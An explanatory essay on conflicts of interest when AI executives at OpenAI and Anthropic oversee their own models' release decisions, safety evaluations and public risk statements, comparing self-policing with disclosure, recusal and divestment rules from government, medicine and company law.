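# Conflicts of interest when AI executives control the product, its safety tests and what is said about its risks

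## What the conflict is and who holds which role

Companies that build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, test them for dangers before releasing them. The developer usually runs the tests, decides whether the results are good enough and tells the public how dangerous the model is. At OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, the chief executive can take part in all three jobs, while his wealth or standing depends on how well the product does. Doctors, accountants, lawyers and engineers have long had rules for this kind of conflict of interest, and most of the remedies now proposed for AI companies come from those professions.

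### The definition

*Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest* defines a conflict of interest as "a set of circumstances that creates a risk" that a secondary interest will unduly influence someone's professional judgment about a primary one. It is a chapter of a 2009 report by the US Institute of Medicine, then the health arm of the National Academies. The report drew on the account of conflicts of interest in medicine that the political philosopher Dennis Thompson (1993) gave in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest*. The primary interest is whatever the role exists to serve, such as the patient's welfare for a doctor or sound results for a researcher. Secondary interests include money, promotion, recognition and favours to friends or students. Most are legitimate, as long as the professional gives them less weight than the primary interest when making decisions.

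Rules on conflicts of interest focus on money because regulators can count it. The report's committee said explicitly that money is not necessarily more corrupting than other secondary interests. An AI executive who wants above all to be first to build a superhuman machine has such an interest, but it does not appear in any share register.

A conflict of interest is a situation that exists whether or not the person ever gives way to it, so pointing one out doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing. If it does distort the person's judgment, that is misconduct and calls for different procedures. People in this position often reply that money would never sway them. The National Academies committee answered that outsiders can rarely establish motives, and that an inquiry thorough enough to try would be slow and intrusive. Others ask the public to judge their decisions and leave their finances alone.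 But many of the people affected by a decision can't judge it, and experts who can may not be able to do so until the harm is done. This problem applies with some force to AI, because the developer holds the unpublished test results.

The analogy with medicine is imperfect in one respect, because a doctor's primary interest is almost always clear, whereas a company executive has a real duty to shareholders. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must by law balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. An executive could therefore say that profit is one of his obligations, and that he faces what the committee calls a conflict of obligation, in which two legitimate duties conflict, as when a doctor must keep a patient's confidence and also protect the person whom the patient may infect. This seems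 right about the company's revenue, but it does not cover the executive's own shares or reputation. It also does not cover how he reads evidence, since a duty to shareholders may be a reason to accept a risk but not to misread a test.

Institutions can also have conflicts of interest. The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, counts the financial interest of a researcher's employer as well as the researcher's own. Similarly, a safety tester who owns no shares in the AI company they work for is still employed by a firm that earns more if the model is released. The committee thought payments to an individual were usually more worrying than payments to an institution, which suggests looking at executives first, but not only at them.

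### One model, three roles

Running the product means deciding when to release a model, to whom, and on which platform, such as a chatbot app, a developer interface or a social network. Judging its safety means testing the model for dangerous abilities or behaviour and deciding whether the safeguards are sufficient. Speaking about its risks covers everything the company and its leaders tell outsiders about them, from the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) to interviews, testimony and stock-market filings.

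OpenAI's model Astra, which the company was preparing for release in the summer of 2026, shows how the roles overlap. The release was governed by OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, a safety framework, meaning a developer's published rules on which risks it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. A model first goes through automated tests with warning levels that OpenAI has set in advance. The results go into a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel, which can find that the model has reached a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper evidence such as laboratory studies. The finding rests on "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, not on the scores alone. A further report sets out the safeguards, and the panel then recommends release, more testing or stronger protections.

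The panel makes recommendations, but the chief executive or someone he designates makes the decision, and may accept any remaining risk or act without the panel's participation. The same office appoints the panel's chair and its members, who serve renewable one-year terms.

In the first week of August, OpenAI's tests showed a jump in Astra's coding and hacking abilities. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the framework's top level, "Critical", and published that conclusion the next day. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems on its own, or attack well-defended targets with little or no human guidance. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*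 (2026), OpenAI called the finding preliminary, paused work on Astra that did not meet tighter security rules, and promised to ask government agencies and independent safety organisations to test the model's hacking abilities before deployment.

Within days, one company ran the tests, interpreted them, changed its plans for the product and announced the danger. It acted cautiously, and the episode is not evidence of bias. But under the framework, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, could himself have appointed the panel that interpreted the tests, decided on release and written the public statement.

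OpenAI's deployment rules are changing. The company wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet Californian and European law, but that document still refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for how OpenAI decides on deployment. In August OpenAI said it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) was describing a safety review at every stage from training to public release, with findings that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review. A day later, Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, still placed the final decision with Altman or his delegate. The wording also matters outside the company. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), twelve developers have published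 safety frameworks since a 2024 summit in Seoul, and new laws increasingly base reporting duties on them.

### Who decides at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic's decision-making is harder to trace. Stokel-Walker found that the prospectus for its November 2026 public share sale did not make clear who has the final say on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, told him that he had seen no explicit mandate to defer to the board. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reads version 3.0 of the company's safety framework as giving a veto over big advances in capability to the chief executive, one other senior officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). The LTBT is a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and elect most of its directors. Mowshowitz calls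 these commitments "soft" because Anthropic can rewrite the text whenever it likes. It does so often. Version 3.2 dates from 29 April 2026, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

Executives' financial stakes are easier to see at Anthropic, because a company that lists its shares must publish who owns them. Financial Express, an Indian newspaper, reported from the prospectus that each of the seven co-founders had between about 241 million and 245 million shares on 30 September 2026. Those figures include some options and stock awards and, for the chief executive Dario Amodei, shares that he votes on behalf of others. A one-dollar move in the share price changes the paper value of a holding that size by roughly $240 million. The founders also control 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a jointly owned entity in which each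 has one vote.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides on release | The chief executive or his delegate, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group | Unclear from the prospectus; Mowshowitz lists vetoes for the chief executive, another officer, the board and the LTBT |
| Who receives the safety findings | The Safety Advisory Group, whose members the chief executive or his delegate appoints | The LTBT gets regular briefings, and can request outside review of the company's periodic Risk Reports |
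| Who can overrule | The board; its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt a release | The LTBT, indirectly, by replacing directors |
| Who has spoken on risk | The company in its own posts; chief scientist Jakub Pachocki in the press | Amodei, in published essays |
| What is at stake | Altman's position and his outside investments; the foundation that controls the company owns 26% of it | Amodei's roughly 245 million shares, on the prospectus's count, and his vote among the founders |

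OpenAI's foundation has an institutional conflict of interest as the company's overseer. It appoints the commercial company's directors and houses the committee that can stop a release, but its endowment grows if the company does well. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that in such a position it is "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

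The National Academies committee treated the severity of a conflict of interest as a matter of degree and proposed six factors for judging it. Three concern the likelihood of undue influence: how much the secondary interest is worth, how long and close the relationship is, and how much discretion the person has. The other three concern the possible harm: the value of the primary interest, how far the consequences reach, and how accountable the person is to others.

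The AI companies score badly on most of these criteria. Anthropic's founders have been with the company since 2021 and own very large stakes in it. At OpenAI, deciding whether a model has reached a threshold is a matter of judgment, and the chief executive can act without the advisory panel. On consequences, the risks in OpenAI's governance framework include a model contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to a billion dollars of damage, in one incident. The companies' best defense is on accountability, since both have bodies with power over management. But the committee required reviewers to be effective, independent and free of conflicts themselves. OpenAI's advisory panel plainly does not meet this condition, because the person it advises appoints its members. It is much less clear whether OpenAI's SSC and Anthropic's LTBT meet it.

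### Why the bias can run either way

The worry is that executives will play down risk, because a release brings in revenue and keeps customers from leaving for a rival. A high risk rating costs money because, under the OpenAI framework, a model rated "High" needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one rated "Critical" also needs them during development. Anyone who wants the model released by a certain date has a reason to treat a borderline result as a pass.

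But facts that warn of a model's danger can also advertise it, because they show how capable it is. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November 2026, it rated the model Critical and announced in the same launch what the model could do. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* lists 81 previously unknown flaws in the Firefox browser and working exploits for 948 vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. A security firm choosing a tool could read the risk rating much like a product specification. None of this shows that OpenAI exaggerated, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, itself classed the 81 flaws as high severity.

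Warnings of catastrophe can also help a company raise money, since an investor who believes that a technology could upend the world may pay more for a share in it. The executive who gives the warning gains prestige and a hearing as the responsible one. Rules can also favour those who call for them. If every developer must pay for the same expensive tests, a company with billions in revenue can easily afford them, while a small rival may not survive the expense.

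A subtler conflict arises in the OpenAI framework, which lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a highly capable model without comparable ones. This gives OpenAI some reason to judge a competitor's safeguards inadequate. The framework limits that incentive by requiring OpenAI to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that relaxing its safeguards adds no meaningful risk overall, announce the change and remain more protective than the competitor.

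These pressures need not cancel out, because they can affect different statements. The same executive might understate the danger of the model his company sells now and overstate the danger of one it will build in three years, or of one a rival is building. A listener who knows that the executive has a stake therefore cannot tell from that alone whether he is understating or overstating a risk.

Costly decisions do not settle the question of motive either. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Earlier that month, OpenAI had said it was holding back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra for similar reasons. Such decisions count against the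 view that executives always put revenue first, but they are compatible with both sincere concern and a wish to look more responsible than competitors. Both motives are probably present. Outsiders cannot separate them, which is why conflict-of-interest rules address circumstances rather than motives.

### The remedies

Disclosure means telling the people affected that a conflict exists and how large it is. The conflicted person still makes the decision, and the National Academies committee considered disclosure usually necessary but insufficient.

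Recusal takes the conflicted person out of a particular decision, so Altman or Amodei would let someone else decide on a release. It helps only if the replacement has real authority and no similar stake, which is a problem where the obvious deputies are co-founders with their own shares.

Divestment means selling or giving up the interest that creates the conflict. An executive can sell shares, but not ambition or fame.

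Independent oversight is review by people who do not gain from the decision and who can find out about it, report on it publicly or stop it. They may serve on a body within the company's structure, such as the SSC or the LTBT, or work for an outside auditor or a public regulator.

Structural separation is a rule that bars the same people from running two activities, or the same firm from owning both. It could take safety testing away from the developer, or separate a developer from a channel of public debate such as X, the social network that Elon Musk owns alongside the AI company xAI.

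## The case for letting developers police themselves

Each of these remedies takes some power or wealth away from the people who run an AI company. Supporters of self-policing think this is a mistake, because it moves decisions from people who understand the models to people who do not. They can accept that executives have a conflict of interest and still argue that a developer has strong reasons to be careful, and that checks inside the company can deal with what remains of the conflict. President Trump said in September 2026 that AI firms should police themselves (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

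### Knowledge, speed and the cost of error

A developer's staff know things about a model that nobody else does. They chose its training data, watched its abilities change during training, and can test it without the safeguards that apply to customers. They can also act quickly, as OpenAI did with Astra's test results in August. A government agency would have had to learn of the results, get secure access to the model and repeat the tests before acting.

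The argument is that developers have a motive to be careful because mistakes can hurt their business. A company whose model helps someone attack a hospital can lose customers and staff, and it can lose in court. Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns over children's safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. An executive whose wealth is mostly company stock would bear part of such a loss, so the shares that create his conflict of interest also give him a reason to be careful.

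Companies sometimes hold back products they could legally sell. In late September OpenAI delayed its next model over safety concerns. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who now runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called the delay a good decision in an NPR interview (WBOI, *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, 2026).

But Toner also said that there is no settled science of how to develop AI safely, and that all the companies are improvising. A developer may therefore not know enough to release a model safely, even if it knows the model better than anyone else does.

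Liability has a limit too, because it deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. According to Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's prospectus, the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, so a billion-dollar incident would hurt it without ruining it. An accident costing several trillion dollars would bankrupt it, but its owners can't lose more than they have put in, however great the harm. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. The deterrent is therefore weakest for the catastrophes that AI executives say they fear most.

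### Checks inside the company

Safety frameworks are the best-known internal check. A developer writes down its thresholds before a model exists, when no launch date is at stake. An executive who later wants to release a dangerous model must break or rewrite a published rule, which employees and journalists may notice.

A company can also make one senior person responsible for the framework. Anthropic calls this person the Responsible Scaling Officer, and in October 2024 Jared Kaplan took over the role from Sam McCandlish. Both are co-founders. A co-founder has enough influence to be heard, but also has much the same financial interest as the chief executive.

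Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed a fuller arrangement, taken from a standard banking model, in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). The first line is the research and product teams, which create the risks and have to manage them day to day. The second is specialists in risk, security and compliance, who set rules for those teams and challenge their judgments. The third is internal audit, which checks whether everyone else does what they claim to do. It reports to the board of directors, not to the managers whose work it examines.

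Suppose a model shows dangerous knowledge in a test about biological weapons, and the product team reruns the test with different instructions until the score falls below the threshold. The risk specialists should object. If they keep quiet because their boss wants the launch, an internal auditor can still compare the full log of test runs with the report sent to the chief executive and tell the board what the report left out. The auditor needs to know only whether the company followed its own procedure, not whether the model is dangerous.

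In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett acknowledged that internal audit slows work, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. Banks have had trouble with internal checks as well. In a 2015 paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Isabella Arndorfer and Andrea Minto found that risk-takers in the first line of defence often had the wrong incentives and that the specialists meant to check them lacked independence and expertise. They proposed adding external auditors and bank supervisors as a fourth line of defence. Banking, the industry AI companies would be copying, therefore doesn't rely on internal checks alone.

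Sworn testimony about OpenAI describes how an internal check can fail. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, said in a deposition that Altman, the chief executive, had once told her, wrongly, that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. She answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*. Murati now runs a competing AI company and testified in a lawsuit brought by Musk, who owns another, so her account needs some caution. If it is right, the check was weak because a senior manager had to take the chief executive's word for what the lawyers had said, when an auditor who reported to the board could have asked them.

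David Robinson, who left OpenAI in 2026 after three and a half years, thinks the problem goes beyond any one executive. In an NPR interview, WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), he said OpenAI's habit of releasing models and learning from the results had worked well for chatbots. For systems that act in the world, he wants the redundancy of commercial aviation or nuclear power, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a disaster. He said AI companies don't yet have that redundancy, and that government could make it an expectation.

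### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is the closest thing to an official version of self-policing. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The accord makes every company responsible for developing its own technology safely and sets out four "layers of controls and audits", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that members of Trump's AI task force met the companies on 3 December and agreed dates for each layer. The White House's list for that meeting names SpaceX in place of xAI.

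| Layer | What each company undertakes | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment in training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models do not hack into systems | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum standards in place by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
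| External auditor or evaluator | Have an independent party assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that problems are fixed | "Aim" to hold a meeting on compliance by 31 January 2027 |

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the Accord a significant positive step that should give people more confidence in the technology. It goes further than a company assessing itself, because it brings in an outside auditor and gives directors a defined job. It resembles Schuett's scheme, but leaves open whether the internal team answers to the chief executive or to the board. A chief executive who oversees the team can choose which of its findings the board hears about, unless the outside auditor finds the same problems.

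The Accord has no legal force, though Mascellino reports that Trump described it as morally binding. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it creates no common, government-appointed auditor and prescribes no single method of testing, so a company can choose its auditor and, to a large extent, how it is tested. None of the four clauses mentions publishing the auditor's findings or stopping a release. The signatories acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

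Nine weeks after the signing, the White House's announcement was mostly a timetable. The deadlines are close, so outsiders will soon be able to see whether the companies have hired auditors, though it may be much harder for them to learn whether those auditors found any problems.

### Founders whom shareholders cannot outvote

Internal checks are of little use if investors can replace careful managers with less careful ones. Anthropic addresses this by preventing shareholders from voting its founders out. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, calls this a "novel capital and corporate governance structure".

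The structure depends on a single Class F share. Founder LLC holds it, and the seven co-founders are initially the LLC's only members. The share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, however many ordinary shares the company issues, but no right to profits. Its votes also count in the election of directors, except for the majority whom the LTBT elects.

A majority of Founder LLC's members decides how it votes, so any four of the seven can direct the whole 50.1%, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. The founders also vote their own ordinary shares, which give each of them about 1.6% of the total after the share sale, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. If all seven voted the same way, they would have roughly 61%.

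Anthropic justifies giving its founders voting control by saying they are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to a filing that The Straits Times quotes. In the same filing, the company warns investors that the structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its financial interests, even in the long term. The structure also makes a hostile takeover or a vote to remove directors harder, according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*. This is an advantage for safety because when Amodei paused the general release of new models on 30 November, shareholders who disliked the decision could sell their shares but not outvote him.

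Dual-class shares protect founders just as well from shareholders who want more caution. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, compares Anthropic's share structure with the one that gives Zuckerberg control of Meta. His control protected Meta from activist shareholders who tried for years to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and the company pushed back until it agreed to the $18 billion settlement. Whether founder control makes a company safer depends on what the founders want, which the share structure does not determine.

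The founders also still have a financial interest in the company. The Class F share pays nothing, but they kept nearly all their ordinary shares after the sale. They have pledged to give 80% of their equity to charity, which weakens their personal motive but doesn't remove it, because a higher share price still gives them more to keep and more to donate. Anthropic warns in the prospectus that its founders' interests may differ from those of other shareholders.

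In *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), a Los Angeles Times columnist objected that investors must simply trust seven people to always do the right thing for humanity. He was struck by how openly the prospectus warns of catastrophic and existential risks. Mowshowitz, however, thought it mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down how much the company would sacrifice for safety. Mowshowitz's point matters more to the case for founder control, which rests on the founders' willingness to make sacrifices that other shareholders would refuse.

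### The pause pledge

Anthropic has already withdrawn one promise to make such a sacrifice. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported that month that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*).

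Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the one that paused could no longer do safety research on the strongest models. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that no company could meet some of the strictest requirements by itself. In place of the pledge, it promised a public roadmap of safety goals and regular reports on risk.

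Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, told TIME that he saw merit in the added transparency. But he worried that without fixed thresholds the danger could rise in small steps, none large enough to trigger an alarm. Mowshowitz's complaint that Anthropic's commitments are "soft" applies especially here, because the company removed its most demanding commitment by publishing a new version of the document.

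Anthropic's reasoning about competition is persuasive, but it weakens the case for self-policing. If stopping alone would put any developer at too great a disadvantage, a voluntary promise to stop will fail when the race is closest, and only a rule that binds all the competitors can prevent that. The new condition also requires someone to judge how far ahead Anthropic is. The people who make that judgment own shares in the company and would lose money if it paused, so they have a reason to see their rivals as close behind.

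The pause in November 2026 complicates this picture, because Anthropic held back new models even though its policy no longer contained its 2023 pledge. However, OpenAI was already withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, so Anthropic had less to lose by waiting. The pause also applied to releasing models, whereas the pledge covered training them. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic agreed to admit embedded evaluators on its own but said that any slowing of development would have to be industry-wide.

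### Relying on the right people

Toner objects to any arrangement in which this much depends on who is in charge. She was one of the four OpenAI directors who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, and in November 2026 she discussed his trustworthiness on *Decoder*, a podcast from The Verge. According to Infobae's *Exdirectora de OpenAI advirtió que las empresas de IA usan esta tecnología* (2026), she said her own position on him was clear, but that the world would be in a bad way if its hopes depended on one person being trustworthy. She therefore favours different structures and a say for more people with more perspectives.

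Her objection applies equally to honest and dishonest executives, because even an honest one can misjudge a risk, give in to pressure from a rival or leave the job to someone worse. She had raised a related point with NPR in September, asking whether companies locked in a race could be trusted to weigh risk as the public would want.

Anthropic can reply that it relies on seven founders, none of whom controls the Class F share alone. This is better than relying on one person, but the seven left OpenAI together in 2020, two of them are brother and sister, and all hold stakes of nearly the same size. Pressure that sways one is therefore likely to sway the others.

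## The case for disclosure, recusal and divestment

Conflict-of-interest rules in government, medicine and company law reflect the same doubt Toner has about relying on the right people, but they usually let people with conflicts keep their jobs. Supporters of this approach think AI companies could do the same. An executive would publish their outside holdings, let others make the decisions when the company deals with a firm they part-own, and sell any holding that affects too much of their job.

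The main attraction of disclosure, recusal and divestment is that they let a company keep an expert who has a conflict of interest. Many people who could run an AI laboratory or judge a test for dangerous abilities have worked for, advised or invested in an AI company, so a rule that excluded all of them would leave few candidates.

### Recuse, sell or get a waiver

US federal officials work under a strict recusal rule. Section 208 of title 18 of the US Code, a criminal statute, bars executive-branch employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter that would have a direct and predictable effect on their financial interests. The ban also covers matters affecting the interests of a spouse, a minor child, a business partner, an organisation they serve as a director or employee, or a prospective employer. Giving advice or making a recommendation counts as taking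 part. A wilful violation can bring up to five years in prison. The president and vice-president are exempt.

Suppose a defense official owns $500,000 of shares in a chip maker, and her office is about to choose a chip supplier. She can recuse herself and leave the contract to a colleague. She can sell the shares, and the Office of Government Ethics can let her defer the capital gains tax if she puts the money into government bonds or diversified funds. Or she can disclose the holding to the official who appointed her and ask for a waiver. Before she works on the contract, that official must find in writing that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the integrity of her work. The public can request a copy of the waiver.

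Waivers are useful when a conflict covers most of the job. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in 2025, and he could not have done that job while recusing himself from everything that affected those two industries. He and his firm, Craft Ventures, sold more than $200 million of crypto-related investments. The White House counsel then gave him one waiver for crypto and another for AI, reasoning that his remaining interests were too small to sway him. In November 2025, The New York Times counted 708 technology investments that Sacks held, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied using his position for profit.

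The waivers let the government use an adviser who knew the industry, and gave the public written reasons it could dispute. But they left a conflict in place, and a waiver's value depends on the independence of the person who approves it. The lawyer who approved these worked for the president who had chosen Sacks. The equivalent at an AI company would be a board that let the chief executive decide on a release even though he owned shares, and published its reasons for doing so.

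### Rules for company insiders

Company law is more lenient. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both Delaware corporations, and section 144 of the state's corporation law covers deals in which a director or officer has a personal interest. Before 2025 the section mainly said that such a conflict did not by itself make a deal void, and judges worked out the rest case by case. An amendment signed in March 2025 protects the insider from damages if the deal passes any one of three tests:

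- A majority of the disinterested directors, knowing the material facts, approve the deal in good faith and without gross negligence. If most of the board has a conflict, a committee of at least two disinterested directors must approve or recommend it.
- Disinterested shareholders approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote.
- The deal is fair to the company and its shareholders.

An executive may therefore propose a deal with a company he part-owns, argue for it and profit from it, as long as he discloses his interest and others approve the deal. A federal official with a similar stake could not recommend it. Companies have some reason to set looser rules, since a founder's contacts can bring in good business.

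The larger problem for AI safety is that when a release raises the share price, the chief executive gains along with every other shareholder, and company law generally treats this as a healthy alignment of interests rather than a conflict. Delaware law takes the same approach to public benefit corporations. Under section 365, a director's shareholding does not by itself create a conflict when the director balances profit against the public benefit. So although the law protects shareholders from an executive who enriches himself at their expense, it doesn't protect the public when executives and shareholders both profit from a dangerous release.

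Under Item 404 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's Regulation S-K, a listed company must disclose any transaction above $120,000 in which a director, executive officer, large shareholder or close relative has a material interest. It must name the person, give the value of their interest and describe how it reviews such deals. But an executive's interest does not count as material if it comes only from owning shares in the company on the other side of the deal, and insiders and their relatives together own less than 10% of that company. A stake worth hundreds of millions of dollars in a very large company could therefore go unreported.

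These rules don't yet give the public a view of OpenAI. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reports that the company submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus in June 2026. Marketplace's *OpenAI delayed its IPO. That makes private investors happy* (2026) reports that in September Altman postponed the share sale until OpenAI could "make confident safety decisions". The delay may well be good for safety, but it also puts off the public filing that would disclose his dealings with the company. Anthropic has gone through the process, so Financial Express could list each founder's holdings.

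### Researchers and drug advisers

Medicine has conflict-of-interest rules for the people who run risky trials. Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare metabolic disorder, died in September 1999, four days after researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave him an experimental gene therapy. James Wilson, who directed the university's gene therapy institute, had founded Genovo, a company that helped fund the institute. He and the university owned shares in it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) found that the research team had broken the trial's rules, for instance by treating Gelsinger when his blood ammonia was above the permitted limit, but nobody established that the shareholdings caused these failures.

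The profession tightened its rules without waiting for such proof. In 2000 the American Society of Gene Therapy said that anyone who selects patients for a trial, obtains their consent or manages their treatment should hold no equity in the company sponsoring it. A year later the Association of American Medical Colleges recommended that researchers with a significant financial interest in a study on people should not conduct it unless they can show compelling circumstances, such as a skill nobody else has.

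An AI company could copy this without removing anyone from office. It could pay its safety testers, and the panel that interprets their results, in cash or diversified funds instead of company shares, and make sure no bonus depends on a launch date. This would be expensive in an industry that pays its staff largely in equity, but frontier developers can afford it. The testers would still depend on the company for their jobs, and the chief executive would keep his stake.

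The FDA's advisory committees provide some evidence on whether people with financial ties judge differently. These panels of outside experts vote on questions such as whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. Members report their financial interests, and the agency can exclude them or grant a waiver. Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) examined 15,739 votes that 1,379 members cast between 1997 and 2011.

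Members with a financial interest only in the company whose drug was under review had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favor, compared with members who had no ties. Members who sat on advisory boards only for that company had 4.97 times the odds. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting for the company, these ratios would correspond to chances of about 60% and 83%. Members with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no statistically significant difference in voting from members with no ties.

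The result supports judging each tie separately, because a ban on all ties would have excluded many experts whose votes showed no clear lean. It is less encouraging for AI executives, since a founder whose fortune is in one developer resembles the members with a tie to a single company. The pattern appeared among people who had already reported their interests, and laboratory experiments have found that disclosure can make advice more biased. But the study cannot show that money changed anyone's vote, because companies may hire advisers who already think well of their drugs.

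### Sam Altman's outside investments

Altman's investments are the best-documented test of these rules at an AI company. He holds no direct equity in OpenAI, but before leading it he ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and built a personal portfolio of hundreds of companies, some of which later signed deals with OpenAI. According to a Wall Street Journal investigation from April 2026, carried by Mint, some of the directors who dismissed him in 2023 felt they knew too little about these holdings to tell how he might gain from deals he pursued for OpenAI. After he returned, a new board set up an audit committee to review such conflicts and strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, but never published the details.

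Musk's lawsuit revealed more about Altman's investments than the board had. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused Altman of betraying its non-profit mission and steering it towards companies he had a stake in. In May 2026 Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, showed the court a list of nine companies that Altman had invested in and that had done business with OpenAI. Altman's holdings were worth more than $2 billion at the end of 2025, according to the Bulgarian site Investor.bg, which drew on Reuters. They included $1.7 billion in the nuclear fusion company Helion, $633 million in the payments company Stripe and $258 million in the anti-ageing company Retro Biosciences. He also had $3.2 million in the chip maker Cerebras, which has a $10 billion computing deal with OpenAI.

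Altman's testimony shows how broadly the word "recusal" can be used. He said he had been recused on both sides of a 2024 power agreement between OpenAI and Helion, and had not signed it. Molo also asked about the content partnership that OpenAI negotiated with Reddit in May 2024, when Altman was a large Reddit shareholder. Altman replied that other people had been in the room with him and that the board was to approve all the final terms, which he called a standard corporate recusal. Section 208 would have barred an official with such a holding from taking part in the negotiations.

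Altman proposed that OpenAI put roughly $500 million into a funding round that would have valued Helion at about $35 billion. At the earlier valuation of $5.4 billion, his $1.7 billion stake was about 31% of Helion. At $35 billion, the same share would be worth about $11 billion, before dilution by the new shares. OpenAI's investment could therefore have added about $9 billion to his wealth on paper.

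Recusal can work for a deal like this because the deal has a price and a date, and other people can judge it without the chief executive. Others at OpenAI did so and refused the investment, which is good evidence that the process can work even when the chief executive wants something badly. Helion then sought a smaller round at a $15 billion valuation, which would make his share worth about $4.7 billion.

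Still, everyone involved knew the proposal was Altman's. According to Mint, some employees avoided the Slack channel about the investment because they worried that their comments might end up in court. OpenAI later signed a contract that lets it buy up to 50 gigawatts of Helion's electricity by 2035, and Helion cited the contract in talks with investors. Altman left Helion's board in March 2026 as the two companies discussed working together at scale. He no longer owed duties to both companies, but he kept his shares in Helion.

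Altman's recusal at OpenAI also could not cover his dealings with OpenAI's investors. While SoftBank was negotiating a $40 billion investment in OpenAI, Altman asked it to join an earlier Helion funding round, and it did. SoftBank may have liked Helion on its merits, but an investor that wants good terms from OpenAI also has a reason to please its chief executive, and no vote by OpenAI's directors would remove that reason.

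### The defence and the inquiries

Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, testified that Altman had been "forthright" and "proactive and transparent" about his other companies, according to Hindustan Times. If so, Altman did what Delaware law mainly requires of an insider, since the directors knew of his interests and could decide accordingly. The public can't check Taylor's account because the board has not released its policy or the audit committee's findings.

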